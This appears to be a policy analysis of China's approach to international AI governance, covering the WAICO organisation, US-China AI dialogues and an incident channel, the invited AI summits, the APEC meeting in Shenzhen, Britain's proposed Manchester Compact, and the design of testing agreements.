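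The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the founders. India is the only SCO member that has not signed. The nine that have are the same nine whose leaders accepted the SCO's 2025 statement on AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, had not signed by August. Thailand had not signed either, although its leader attended the Shanghai conference.

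### Whether the agreement is in force

Signing a treaty of this kind usually signals that a government intends to join, but the government is bound only once it approves the text at home. China was the first to approve the agreement, through the Standing Committee of its legislature in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China said then that it was still preparing the organisation for full operation. The Russian government accepted the agreement around 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, Vesti.ru reported.

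The agreement was therefore probably not yet in force in early December. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date it takes effect, but the same article gives that date for the Russian government's decree, which is probably what it refers to. Sources also use the word "founder" loosely. Chinese officials first used it for the 29 original signatories, but EconoTimes applies it to all 38, and Iran, which signed on 31 July, also calls itself a founding member.

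### What the agreement provides

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it is not a UN agency and does not report to the General Assembly. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation on AI and global AI governance. SESEC gives the fullest description of its structure, in which a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

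SESEC lists three priorities:

- capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

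Other descriptions give more prominence to rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. RCC is a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, six of which signed. Klerk.ru also lists coordinating national AI strategies.

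The agreement on safety is general. Members want AI to be safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy, and want to reduce its risks. None of the functions in these accounts involves testing models before release, limiting how they are trained or tracking chips. The Council's power to create subsidiary bodies would let it add a technical committee on safety later without starting a new organisation, though this is only a possibility.

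WAICO's emphasis seems to have shifted since 2025. Ma had said the body would start with technical and ethical guidelines, but training now comes first. Most signatories want help using AI more than rules for building it, so the change may reflect what they asked for. It also makes WAICO less relevant to frontier AI. A WAICO rule on frontier AI, like an SCO one, would mainly restrict Chinese companies.

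SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, and gives no voting rule or formula for contributions. These details matter to the dispute over WAICO's purpose, because deciding by consensus in the Council would give Lesotho a veto over Chinese proposals, at least formally, while weighting votes by contributions could give China control.

### The case that WAICO supplements the UN

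The UN endorsed helping poorer countries with AI in its 2024 resolution, but it has very little to give them. China has engineers, universities, companies that sell at low prices and models that anyone can download. An organisation that channels some of this to Zambia or Laos would do what the UN asked governments to do, at no loss to the UN.

Sam Daws makes this case well in an interview with Global Times. He advises the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and once worked for Kofi Annan at the UN. He thinks WAICO can work with UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. In his view, training works best when donors coordinate it with other partners, each government chooses its own priorities, and the tools suit local languages and conditions. Chinese open models help with the last of these because local developers can adapt them.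 Daws hopes WAICO will also help with standards, so that a robot made in one country can run software from another.

Supporters cite Guterres's welcome more than any other evidence. In Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His attendance at the founding suggests that he did not regard WAICO as a rival to the UN.

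But the remark is a fairly weak endorsement. Guterres was linking WAICO to an earlier Chinese proposal, not giving it a role in the UN's work, and a Secretary-General cannot commit the member states. At the same event, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, which is a more ambitious role than the supporting one it is supposed to play.

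### The case that WAICO will become a bloc

Two months before the signing, Leiden University researcher Arindrajit Basu gave the clearest version of the opposing view in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026). Basu expects China to use WAICO to build an early consensus on AI governance and then to coordinate positions at the UN. Members would discuss a text in Shanghai, where China is host and probably the main donor, and arrive in New York or Geneva with the wording settled. They could do this without breaking any UN rule, and other governments would find the wording hard to reopen.

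Basu thinks those positions would favour state control over individual rights. He expects training and equipment to carry the same values, and gives the example of a Chinese language model that may censor material on the right to protest wherever a customer runs it. On this view, China's diplomacy at the UN and its technical aid support each other, because aid increases China's influence and UN language makes its approach to governance look legitimate.

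Technical standards could have the same effect less visibly. If members' ministries adopt Chinese specifications for data or AI agents, products built to them become the easy choice, and switching later is expensive. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure lending and construction programme, and leaves open whether members will get real pluralism or end up with Chinese standards. The commentator in The Business Times likewise thinks WAICO can influence how countries use AI without formal authority, and that Westerners are wrong to dismiss it as a show.

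*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, is harsher still and warns that China wants to export illiberal rules. It also gives a reason to doubt that China will succeed. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space, which they revised in 2014, but even some countries that wanted binding rules did not support it. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, agrees that China has a poor record of founding bodies to govern technology. She finds this offer more attractive than most, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and did not build the existing institutions, but she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before believing in it.

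Basu also doubted that developing countries would follow China's lead, and wrote in May that they had not backed its new institutions. The July signatures have made that remark out of date. His broader point may still be right, since a government can sign to get training and then ignore China's views on speech.

### Pax Silica

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, gives a different explanation in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). He says WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, which dates from late 2025. Ng and Chan list Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, the Philippines and India among the group's signatories. The European Commission later signed on behalf of the EU.

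Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, months before Pax Silica existed, so the proposal cannot have been a response to it. Pax Silica could still have made China hurry, or persuaded it to present WAICO as the more welcoming group. The two groups also serve different needs, so a country could reasonably want to join both. Pax Silica's members are trying to secure their supply of chips and minerals, often to avoid depending on China, while WAICO's members mostly want training and affordable products.

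So far, though, governments seem to be choosing between the two groups. None of the six signatories that Ng and Chan name is among WAICO's first 37, and neither is any EU state. India's decision to join the American group is the most telling, because India has the strongest claim after China to speak for developing countries.

China has sought Western members for WAICO. It invited the European Commission to join, and the Commission told experts from the EU member states about the offer, according to Zerkalo.az's summary of a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. In November, shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for the APEC summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China would welcome the United States as a member (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). China gave up little by making these offers, because it could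 expect both to decline. But the offers carried some risk for anyone planning a disciplined bloc, since a large Western member could obstruct it from within.

### What the record supports so far

WAICO's membership offers some support for both views of its purpose. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Myanmar, whose governments often side with China against the West. They also include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa, which work with both. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked group of mostly rich democracies that Schaefer says WAICO is meant to counter, so they would make poor members of a rival bloc.

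By August, only 11 of the 44 states that the UN classed as least developed had signed up to WAICO. One might expect more of them to have done so if it were simply the best help available. The Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which China runs with Zambia at the UN, has about 80 members by Basu's count, though some are UN bodies. Joining that group requires no treaty, and some governments may just be slow to join WAICO. Still, many that are happy to discuss capacity-building with China have not joined its organisation.

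The mandate mostly supports the first reading, since it puts capacity-building first and refers to the UN throughout. But references to the UN Charter are easy to include, and the mandate also covers harmonising standards and coordinating strategies, the functions that would matter to a bloc. A Council could use those powers modestly or ambitiously.

WAICO has barely begun, so there is little conduct to judge. Officials from member states have met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls its first summit. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea. Another Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. He also blamed American and Israeli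 military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

Iran pursued its own aims at this meeting, including a proposal that China had not made, which suggests that members are not merely receiving instructions. But members can also easily attack the United States and its closest allies in a forum where they are absent, and speeches like this will make it harder to recruit European countries. Iran's request for computing power may be difficult to meet because Chinese developers are themselves short of advanced chips. China can offer training courses and open models far more easily than large amounts of compute.

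A UN vote in November 2026 gives some idea of what a WAICO bloc could achieve. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, had drafted a resolution that called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against letting a few companies or states monopolise it. The General Assembly's economic committee adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews, a Russian technology publication. WAICO did not sponsor the text, and two of the five sponsors had not joined WAICO by August. Even if all 38 WAICO signatories voted yes, at least 41 of the 79 votes came from other states. A united WAICO would therefore give a Chinese proposal a useful start, but the proposal would need about as many votes again from other states.

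On this evidence, WAICO looks like a development organisation that could later become a caucus. The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because a country that trains another's officials for several years usually gains influence over them, even if the training is good and nobody intended to exchange it for support.

### Whether China is reinventing the wheel

China's June 2026 white paper advises governments to reform existing institutions rather than duplicate them. Officials presented it at a press conference on 17 June, where they also said that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). They apparently saw no conflict between this advice and creating a new organization.

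The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO already train officials and write standards or ethical guidance on AI. WAICO's defenders would say that no existing body did the same job, and Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organisation created to deal with the opportunities and challenges of AI, but that is true only on a narrow definition. China could have funded the two older bodies to do more, or pursued its own 2023 suggestion of discussing a new institution within the UN. The United States could not have vetoed such an institution in the General Assembly. But a UN institution would have taken longer to create, and China would have had less say over its location, staff and priorities.

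The closest parallel to WAICO is the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. Both drew their early members mainly from developing countries, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia and Serbia signed both agreements. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague and the World Bank's centre for investment disputes already offered mediation among their other services, but Chinese officials say the new organisation filled a gap because no other intergovernmental organisation dealt only with mediation. In both cases, China founded a separate organisation for an activity that existing bodies carried out alongside other work.

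The mediation body is easier to reconcile with the white paper. A mediator can only help parties who agree to take part, so a government that distrusts the organisation can ignore it without consequence. Technical standards, however, can affect a country that never joins WAICO. It might still import systems built to standards that WAICO's members chose, and might have to adapt its own products to sell to those members.

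WAICO is consistent with China's own advice if that advice only rules out replacing the UN system, because WAICO does not replace any UN body and its members promise to support the UN. It is harder to reconcile with Wang Yi's remark in March 2026 that parallel structures outside the UN are unpopular and unsustainable, because WAICO is legally outside the UN and some of its work runs parallel to that of UN agencies.

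### What would tell the two readings apart

| What to watch | More likely if WAICO supplements the UN | More likely if WAICO is a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Members adopt standards from the UN telecommunication agency and other international bodies | Members adopt Chinese standards first and then promote them internationally |
| Suppliers on the matching platform | Companies from many countries, including rivals of Chinese firms | Almost only Chinese companies |
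| Training | UN agencies help to design and run the courses | China designs the courses alone and includes its own approach to online speech |
| UN negotiations | Members disagree in public and keep their benefits | Members arrive with a common text and vote together |

WAICO's voting rule would be better evidence of its purpose than its budget. China will probably pay for most of the organisation under either reading, because few other members can afford to and rich countries pay for most development organisations. A voting rule that let other members adopt a decision China opposed would place a real constraint on China.

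Common positions among members are not enough to show that the organization is a bloc. EU members and the Group of 77 routinely coordinate before UN meetings, and this is not generally seen as undermining the UN. Showing that the organization is a bloc would take further evidence, such as a member losing training places or equipment after voting against China.

The UN's second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, should be an early test of this, because WAICO's members will have to decide whether to speak separately. Brazil and Kenya are especially worth watching because both have their own active AI policies and good relations with Western governments. If they ask for stronger protection of individual rights than China wants and still participate fully in WAICO's programmes afterwards, the critics' prediction will look much less likely.

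## Whether China will settle frontier AI questions in smaller groups

China also discusses AI in small groups that, unlike the SCO and WAICO, include the United States. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, and China has joined the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.

### Whether two governments should go first

Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, thinks an agreement should start with the United States and China because their companies build most of the models it would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, took a similar view before the May summit in Beijing. It noted that American frontier models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. People could misuse either country's models to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

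Some Chinese specialists also want the two governments to deal with severe risks directly. Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, saw a shared concern that an AI arms race could get out of control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. After the summit, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. A commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) urged the two countries to work towards prohibiting any link between nuclear weapons and autonomous systems, and to set up channels for managing the risks of drones and other unmanned vehicles.

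Chinese officials such as Wang Yi and Guo Jiakun insist that no deal between two powers can replace the UN, and the scholar Zhao Minghao similarly favours joint responsibility but not joint rule. Xiao Qian's point about developing countries' priorities suggests a practical reason for this position, since a two-power deal on frontier risk would leave out most of what those countries want.

The two positions can be combined because one is about where a text starts and the other is about where it gets its authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty satisfied both. The positions would conflict if Washington and Beijing tried to impose a finished text on everyone else, or if one of them refused to take it any further. The second problem already exists. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House repeated his warning against letting dialogue turn into global governance (Stan, 2026,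 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI risks, and their officials met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about possible misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to talk about US export controls, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but there was no second.

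Biden and Xi had more success in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

This is still the clearest restraint on AI that both governments have put in writing. Agreeing to it was also fairly easy, because neither government had any obvious wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither had to prove its compliance to the other. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to hold nuclear arms talks, with little success. China was therefore willing to accept a principle about AI and nuclear weapons while avoiding negotiations over the weapons themselves.

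### Beijing, May 2026

Trump told reporters on his way home from Beijing that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" and possibly working together on them. The Next Web notes that the summit ended without a signed framework for governing AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* adds that neither side's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

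Bessent was the first to mention the main result, an agreement to hold talks between the two governments, and Guo confirmed it on 19 May, as The Standard in Hong Kong reported. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that the "two leading AI powers" should promote AI's development, improve its governance and serve the "common welfare of the international community". He did not use Trump's word "guardrails", and he described two countries acting partly on behalf of others, whereas Trump had described a matter between two leaders.

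### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met his Chinese counterpart again just before Xi's state visit in September. American officials said the meeting was mainly about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

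According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after so many countries joined China's new AI organisation in Shanghai. The American lead in frontier models makes this explanation of US motives doubtful. But it does suggest that some people in China see support from developing countries as a source of strength in talks with Washington. If so, the small and large venues complement each other.

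On 24 September, the day of the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. These statements differ in tone but are compatible, because Xi was asking for human control and neither he nor his spokespeople had offered to slow development.

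Both governments published the results on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
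| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The texts match on everything practical, which is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording. They differ mainly on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and kept using "AI". The dispute is trivial, but it shows that the US may report more agreement than Beijing will confirm.

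Chinese accounts can also overstate how much the two presidents agreed. Wang Yi told reporters that both had said their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's version, in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, attributes the remark to Xi alone. It sounds like a complaint about chip controls, so Trump is unlikely to have made it. Wang also said the two sides had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, but the two published texts mention only an exchange of views.

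### What the incident channel may be worth

Neither government has defined an incident. A stolen model, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid and an agent that escapes its developer's control could all qualify. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

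The military hotline between the two countries is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but little contact followed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China could likewise close the AI channel during an unrelated dispute, which may be exactly when both sides need it.

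There are also signs of a more serious effort. Chinese and US defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts is meant to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

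In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and keep "human judgment firmly in command", and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). That meeting may itself have been the exchange that both governments had promised for November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

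### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the last would cover it only if the strike counted as a major operation. "Involved" could mean that an officer weighs the evidence or only presses a button.

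The American broadcaster VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing about military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

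Bessent may have turned Xi's general phrase into a military commitment, or the leaders may have privately agreed to something that Beijing chose not to publish. Beijing confirmed his account of the May agreement within days, so his claims have some credibility. But until China describes the military understanding itself, it is weaker evidence of Chinese flexibility than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which covered less but was published by both sides.

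An unwritten understanding would be hard to apply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

### How officials reconcile the talks with their principles

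Chinese officials reconcile these talks with their rejection of rule by major powers in two ways. The first is Wang Yi's argument that big countries have special responsibilities as well as equal status. In September he said that China and the United States, as permanent members of the Security Council, share a responsibility to uphold the postwar order.

This works reasonably well for the AI talks so far. When two nuclear powers promise each other that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, they take nothing from other countries. The incident channel is a harder case, because a dangerous flaw in a widely used model would matter in Zambia and Brazil too. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives those countries no right to a warning. If "equal" means equal protection, China should eventually want a wider alert system.

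The principle came under more strain later on 19 November, when Xi and Trump met Vladimir Putin to discuss nuclear weapons and regional wars. The meeting closely resembled co-governance by major powers. Xi told the other two that the world expects major powers to do more to encourage talks, according to Associated Press' *Trump meets with Putin and Xi in China* (2026). Smaller countries feared that the three leaders would make decisions about Ukraine without Kyiv or the rest of Europe, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

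China gave up little of substance at that meeting, though. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a three-way mechanism for crisis communication, but China still insisted that the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits. On AI, too, China readily agrees to talk and to warn but has not yet accepted a limit.

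The second defence is that understandings between two countries feed into wider ones. Guo's remark about the welfare of the international community implies this, as does Wang's call in October for the two countries to discuss global rules. There is little sign of this yet. China chaired the APEC summit less than two months after the Washington agreement, with both presidents and the leaders of 19 other economies present, but the summit's declaration did not take up the incident channel. Two months is a short time in diplomacy, but Kratsios has ruled out the step that the Chinese argument depends on, and Beijing could take it alone only by offering the UN its own commitments from a bilateral text.

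### The invited AI summits

Since 2023, governments have also discussed AI at a series of invited summits outside the UN.

| Summit | Chinese participation | Main text | China signed | United States signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice-minister of science and technology | Declaration on understanding and managing frontier risks | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting | Ministerial statement that included work on thresholds for severe risk | No | Yes |
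| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-premier | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegation | Declaration centred on sharing the benefits of AI | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that China will discuss frontier risk in a Western-led group. Some British politicians opposed inviting China, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied that no serious conversation about AI could leave out the leading AI nations. More than 25 countries, including China, and the EU signed its declaration, according to South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies to reduce them. The declaration was the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since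 a 2018 deal on fishing in the Arctic, according to South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*.

The Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, argued at Bletchley for a larger venue. He said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that China wanted an international mechanism with global participation. Beijing had published its initiative opposing "exclusive groups" weeks earlier. China's attendance at Bletchley suggests that it objects less to small groups than to groups that exclude it.

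Seoul, the exception, was the summit closest in subject to a frontier agreement. The ministers who signed there said they would work on identifying the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. China may have stayed out because it did not want to commit to thresholds. Or it may have disliked the arrangement, since leaders of ten countries and the EU had adopted their own declaration without China the day before. The Beijing company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul that included setting such thresholds for its own models. The Chinese government apparently did not prevent this, which is a small reason to favour the second explanation.

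In Paris, by contrast, China signed while the United States and Britain declined. The text covered access and sustainability at length and severe risks only briefly. China has therefore signed three of the four summit texts, but only the first of those three dealt mainly with frontier AI. None of the texts is binding, so the signatures show where China is willing to appear and what language it can accept, but reveal little about the obligations it would take on.

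### APEC in Shenzhen

As chair of APEC for 2026, China had more control over the agenda in Shenzhen. It proposed a statement on how the digital economy and AI could improve people's well-being, which also covered the risks of unsafe development and widening digital divides, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The leaders of APEC's 21 economies endorsed a statement on AI and other new technologies, but it was about employment and well-being, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

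The APEC leaders' main declaration, the "Shenzhen Outlook", contains little on AI governance. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that AI regulation was one of the two subjects observers expected China to push hardest, but that the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" through its existing AI initiative. They adopted that initiative in South Korea in 2025 to spread the use of AI, build skills and attract investment in infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *APEC leaders adopt joint declaration on deepening cooperation* (2025). The passage on risk, quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, encourages members to address data breaches, online scams and the "deliberate misuse" of new technologies. Like the SCO's declaration, it doesn't mention loss of control.

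APEC works by consensus and its texts are voluntary, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), so the United States could block anything stronger. Trump told the summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The weak outcome is therefore poor evidence of what China wanted. It does suggest that chairing a meeting helps little when Washington objects, and China would have the same problem in any consensus-based venue that includes the United States.

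### Britain's Manchester Compact

The next attempt will probably come through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, the United States, India, Brazil and Russia. Britain will host its leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" and recalled that, after the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups had drawn up principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

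On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee what the proposed "Manchester Compact" should contain. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards:

- humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

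China's position on the plan is unclear, and IBTimes UK's account mentions no Chinese response. Two of the safeguards should be easy for Beijing to accept, because Xi has called for human control of AI in much the same words and Chinese officials often talk about public benefit. Incident reporting would extend something China has already agreed to discuss with the United States, though the Compact would place the duty on companies. Independent assessment would be difficult for Beijing to accept, because foreign experts might want to examine Chinese developers.

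The format could matter as much as the content. The Greek site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, quotes an unnamed person familiar with the British discussions who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". According to the same report, Burnham needs both American and Chinese approval. If Western governments agreed standards first and then invited China to sign, the coalition would be close to what Chinese officials mean by a small circle. According to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States on the day of his UN speech. The partnership will make it harder for Beijing to see Britain as a neutral broker.

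The G20 should suit China better than most small groups, because it includes several large developing countries and works by consensus. The United States may be a bigger obstacle than China, since Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What China has been willing to settle

| Subject | Group | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | United States | Published by both governments |
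| Risks and benefits of AI | United States | Regular dialogue |
| Serious AI incidents | United States | A channel, with "incident" undefined |
| Other military decisions | United States | Reported by the American side only |
| Scientific understanding of frontier risk | Bletchley summit | Declaration that binds nobody |
| Employment, well-being and access to AI | APEC, Paris and New Delhi | Statements that bind nobody |

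Beijing prefers the UN but has also discussed severe risks elsewhere. It seems most flexible when the subject is how the Chinese and US governments themselves act, as with nuclear weapons or crisis warnings. The other 191 UN members would also have little to contribute on these subjects at first. For development and access, Beijing uses groups of every size, probably because it has something to offer in all of them.

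So far, none of the commitments in the table requires a Chinese company to change a model or lets an outsider check anything. China can also leave any of them with few consequences. An optimist would reply that arms control often begins with hotlines and statements of principle, and that limits come later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons, but AI may develop too quickly for limits to wait that long.

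China might, however, accept more than this record suggests. The US government has not offered it a limit on frontier AI, and Trump publicly ruled out negotiating one on the morning of the September summit. Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave things as they were, which may well be true. But Beijing has not had to reveal whether it would accept a limit, because it can call for human control and global rules while Washington refuses to negotiate.

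## How China's preferences would affect an agreement on testing

Governments could probably accept a rule on testing more easily than a limit on training, because developers could still build whatever models they liked. Before a model is released, officials would only need to learn what it can do. China already requires pre-release tests, though mostly for dangers other than those such an agreement would cover.

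### What an agreement would have to settle

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines how a testing system could grow. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests with their government. Independent bodies would later run tests too, and regulators might eventually decide whether a developer may release a model. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems.

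Governments would have to agree on which models to test. Belfield would select them using a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because regulators often don't learn what a model can do until after it has been trained. That threshold would have missed GPT-5. But release tests take place after training, so a short screening test could show whether a model needs a longer one.

The list of dangerous capabilities should be easier to agree on. Belfield expects tests to cover help with cyber and biological weapons, and loss of control. Bessent has suggested that US-China talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese researchers test for much the same things.

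Deciding who runs the tests is harder. Developers know their models best but want them to pass. Outside testers need special access, perhaps even a copy of the model's parameters, which a rival could run or a thief could sell. Companies might give this access to their own government's testers, but probably not to testers from a competitor's government.

Testers can also share results in more or less detail. Reporting only that a model passed reveals very little. A score shows other governments how capable the model is, and the full record of a cyber test may contain working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

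Belfield suggests that if a model fails, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This would be harder on Chinese developers who release open-weight models, because users can strip out added safeguards. The only remedy might be to keep the weights private. Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026, and Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Beijing therefore has a commercial reason to resist strict consequences for failure, even in a UN agreement.

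### What China tests now

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it with the cyberspace regulator. Under technical requirements from 2024, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Most of the risks on the official list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into a power company's network.

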